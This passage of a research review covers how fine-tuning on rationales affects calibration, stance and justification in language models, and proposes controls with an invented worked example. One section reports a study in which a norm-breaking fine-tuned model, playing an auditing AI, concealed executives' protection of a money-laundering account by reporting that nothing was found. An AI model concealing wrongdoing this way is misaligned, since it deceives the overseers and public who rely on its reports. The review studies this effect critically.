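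$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

$B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of answers, and acc and conf are the average accuracy and confidence in the bin.

On 12 of the 18 datasets, training with rationales gave a lower error than training on answers alone. For the five datasets with the largest improvements, the average error was 0.12 for the untrained model, 0.51 after training on answers alone, and 0.06 after training with rationales. Changes in calibration and accuracy had a correlation of 0.97 across datasets, probably in part because a model that gives the same wrong answer ten times out of ten scores badly on both.

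On opinion questions, this benefit is easy to mistake for a better grasp of the group's views, because lower confidence alone can bring a model's answer shares closer to the human ones, as in Jo's experiment. The distance between the two sets of shares isn't enough to show whether the model understands the group better or is only less confident.

### Self-interested reasons after norm-breaking training

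In *Follow the Norm*, Nguyen, Kok-Shun and colleagues (2026) looked at the rationales themselves. They used the fairness and cheating entries from Social Chemistry 101, a collection of rules of thumb about everyday conduct that draws on Reddit posts. Each training record contained a situation, a rule of thumb and an action that follows the rule. For the norm-breaking version, GPT-5 mini wrote an opposite rule and action for the same situation. The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-3.2-11B, Qwen-3.5-9B and Pixtral-12B on each version.

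On new situations, the norm-breaking model used an average of 2.33 self-interested words, compared with 1.09 for the norm-following model. The two models used nearly the same number of words about helping others (0.72 and 0.69).

The models also had to choose whether an AI system should reveal or conceal something in a series of dilemmas, and give a rationale. In one, an auditing system knew that executives had intervened to protect an account used for money laundering. Untrained LLaMA chose to reveal this for the sake of transparency. The norm-breaking version chose to say that the investigation had found nothing, to avoid damaging the company's reputation.

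Two people coded a sample of the rationales without knowing which model had written them. With a neutral prompt, 85% of LLaMA's rationales appealed to self-interest after norm-breaking training, while LLaMA without this training mostly cited safety rules or moral principles. However, each such percentage is based on about 20 rationales. Qwen changed much less, and about 70% of its rationales were still moral after norm-breaking training. Pixtral's results are hard to interpret because more than half of its rationales were incoherent or contradictory even before training.

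The experiment can't show whether the trained reasons or the trained choices caused the shift, because every training record contained both a rule and an action. Separating them would take at least two more versions of each model, one trained on the actions alone and one on the rules alone. The main results also measure styles of justification, not how often each model chose to conceal. On new situations, judges rated 92% of untrained LLaMA's answers as correct by the original norm, compared with 36% of the norm-breaking version's, but each answer was a written rule plus a written action, in the same format as the training data.

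A learned style could plausibly explain the change in words. GPT-5 mini was instructed to write rules that justify behaviour as "strategic self-protection or reputation management". The norm-breaking records it wrote contained an average of 2.15 self-interested words, compared with 0.02 in the norm-following data, and "protect" and "reputation" appeared more than 2,800 times. The model trained on the norm-breaking records used a similar number, 2.33 per answer. The norm-breaking rules and actions were also more than twice as long as the norm-following ones, but length doesn't explain everything, because the balance of self-interested to helpful words changed too. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate the effects of style from those of norms.

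Prompts had effects as large as training did. Under a prompt describing truth as the highest good, every sampled rationale from the norm-breaking LLaMA appealed to moral principles. Under one requiring loyalty and self-preservation, 85% of untrained LLaMA's rationales became self-interested. LLaMA could evidently write both kinds of justification before any fine-tuning. The training may mainly have changed which kind it wrote by default, which matters in practice but is a smaller change than a new set of values.

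### Why scores for prose mislead

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) compares the answers models pick with the answers they write, without first fine-tuning the models on opinions. Ten models answered questions on ten political issues, both as five-point survey items and as open questions with replies of up to 50 words. For the seven open-weight models, the matched scores from the two formats had a correlation of 0.58 and fell on the same side in 70.6% of cases. A gap between a fine-tuned model's picked answers and its written ones could therefore have existed before the fine-tuning.

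Three language models scored the open replies on a five-point scale, and the median was the final score. They were not told which model had written a reply or under which condition. To validate the scores, members of the research team rated 200 replies. Their consensus correlated at 0.85 with the median, and the two were within one point in 95% of cases and on the same side of the scale in 80.5%.

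Some of the gap between the formats therefore comes from the judges. A model whose letter answers and prose always agreed would still appear inconsistent about a fifth of the time. If the human ratings are right, a perfect judge would raise the correlation from 0.58 to only about 0.68 (0.58 divided by 0.85), so a real gap would remain. Judging errors also make changes caused by training look smaller. If a judge puts one essay in five on the wrong side, a true shift of 20 points will look like 12.

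Some of the questions also widen the gap because they have a built-in premise. For example, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues included a question about how immigration depresses wages. A reply that simply answers the question accepts the premise, and the judges may score it as opposing immigration. In the survey format, the model could disagree with the same claim.

The human check doesn't show whether the judges react to vocabulary. In ordinary replies, a side's words and its policies usually go together, so a judge that relied on words alone could still agree with people most of the time. A stricter check would include sentences that pair one side's words with the other side's policy, such as "illegal immigrants deserve a path to citizenship" and "undocumented migrants should be deported". Rationale training makes this stricter check more important, because it may teach a model a side's words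 without its policies.

Models also react to such words. When Macmillan-Scott and colleagues changed only the contested terms in a question, the open-weight models switched sides in 24.0% of survey pairs and 9.8% of open-text pairs. The open-text figure ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% when a single judge was used instead of the median of the three judges. All three agreed on the direction of every average effect, so they can support comparisons between large groups of replies but not verdicts on single ones. Wording could have a similar effect inside a rationale, where a model that has learned to write "illegal immigrants" may then pick a stricter option than it would have picked without a rationale.

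Refusals can also make a model's stance appear to change. Suppose a model writes 40 essays for a policy, 40 against it, and refuses 20 times, so half of its essays support the policy. If training turns 15 of the opposing essays into refusals, support rises to 62% even though the number of supporting essays stays at 40. Refusals may also be unevenly spread. In a part of the study that told models about the user, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable answers to only 59% of the prompts after up to six attempts, and it failed more often when the user was conservative. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues left the model out of that analysis and reported the refusals separately.

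### Controls for a sound experiment

A sound experiment starts with a model that has had no opinion fine-tuning, one fine-tuned on answers alone and one fine-tuned on answers with rationales. The table lists further controls and the explanation each can rule out.

| Control | What it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Filler as long as the rationales | The extra text caused the gain, whatever it said |
| Rationales attached to the wrong answer | The letters alone changed the essays |
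| The other side's answers and rationales, in the same style | Training made the model more argumentative or shifted it in one direction whatever the data |
| Answer-first and rationale-first versions | The gain exists only when the model reasons before it answers |
| Letters and essays on untrained issues | The model repeats answers and arguments it has memorised |
| Separate counts of refusals | The model changed which questions it answers, not which side it takes |

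Filler made of random words from the real rationales is a harder test than a fixed sequence of placeholders, because it keeps the loss high and preserves the vocabulary. Placeholders test only the effect of the format. If a model trained on real rationales does no better than one trained on a jumble of the same words, its gain didn't depend on the reasoning.

Researchers can test whether a model's essays follow the answer letters or the rationales in its training data by attaching rationales to the wrong answers. For example, a record could pair the letter for less government assistance with an argument for more. If the model then wrote essays favouring more assistance, that would show that the rationales influence its prose independently of the letters. Berdoz and colleagues did something similar when they gave candidates arguments from the wrong political side, but they scored only the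 picked answers. To avoid teaching the model to contradict itself, researchers could train the letters and the arguments as separate examples.

Training a second model on the other side's data makes it possible to calculate how much of a change is stance. Let $E_0$ be the share of the untrained model's essays that take the party's side, $E_P$ the share after training on the party's data, and $E_R$ the share after training on its rival's. Then

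$$\text{stance} = \frac{E_P - E_R}{2}, \qquad \text{common shift} = \frac{E_P + E_R}{2} - E_0.$$

The first number measures how far the essays follow the data. The second measures the change that both kinds of training produce, such as a general drift to the left. The calculation works only if the two sets of rationales are alike in length, tone and author. The data in *Follow the Norm* wouldn't meet this condition, because the rationales in one set were much longer than those in the other.

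To compare answer-first and rationale-first versions, researchers need the answer letter each model gives directly, the letter it gives after reasoning, and the side its reasoning takes. Consistency scores like those of Zhang and colleagues don't include this information. Essays also need a separate test, because the poor performance of Kang and colleagues' arguments-only models on closed questions is little evidence of how they would argue at length.

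### One set of results, worked through

With the controls in place, the difference between two models, such as one trained on answers and the untrained model, falls into one of four cells.

| | Essays move | Essays don't move |
|---|---|---|
| **Letters move** | The stance changed in both formats | The model learned to pick answers, and its prose kept its old stance |
| **Letters don't move** | The stance changed in prose, or the essays only took on its vocabulary | No change of stance, so a change in length or tone is only style |

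Suppose researchers train models on answers from a party that wants a smaller state. They test each model on 40 issues left out of training, with 400 letters and 400 essays, and count refusals separately. These invented figures give the share of letters and essays that take the party's side.

| Model | Letters | Essays |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 35% |
| Answers only | 60% | 37% |
| Answers and filler | 61% | 36% |
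| Answers and rationales | 62% | 55% |
| Rival party's answers and rationales | 21% | 17% |

With 400 essays per model, a difference of less than about 7 points between two models could be due to chance. Essays on the same issue also tend to resemble each other, so the true margin is probably wider.

Training on answers alone moved the letters by 20 points and the essays by 2, compared with the untrained model. This result belongs in the top right cell, where the model has learned to pick the party's answers and little else. Adding filler made no further difference, so extra text alone doesn't help here.

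Adding rationales to the answers raised the score on letters by only 2 points but the score on essays by 18, so the difference between these two models belongs in the bottom left cell. Testing only letters would have made the rationales look useless. The rival party's model shows that the direction of the shift depends on the data. In the essays, the stance effect is (55 − 17)/2 = 19 points and the common shift is 36 − 35 = 1 point, so the rationales didn't simply push the model one way or make it more one-sided in general.

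The result in the bottom left cell still has two possible explanations, and comparison with the rival model can't distinguish them because the rival party has its own vocabulary. So the researchers have another model rewrite every essay in neutral terms while keeping its policy recommendation, check a sample by hand, and send the rewritten essays to the judge. If the share for the model trained with rationales drops from 55% to 40%, while the share for the model trained on answers alone stays at 37%, the remaining gap of 3 points could be chance. The model would mostly have learned the party's way of talking from the rationales, as the second hypothesis predicts. If the share stays near 55%, the essays recommend the party's policies even in neutral terms, and the first hypothesis is the better explanation.
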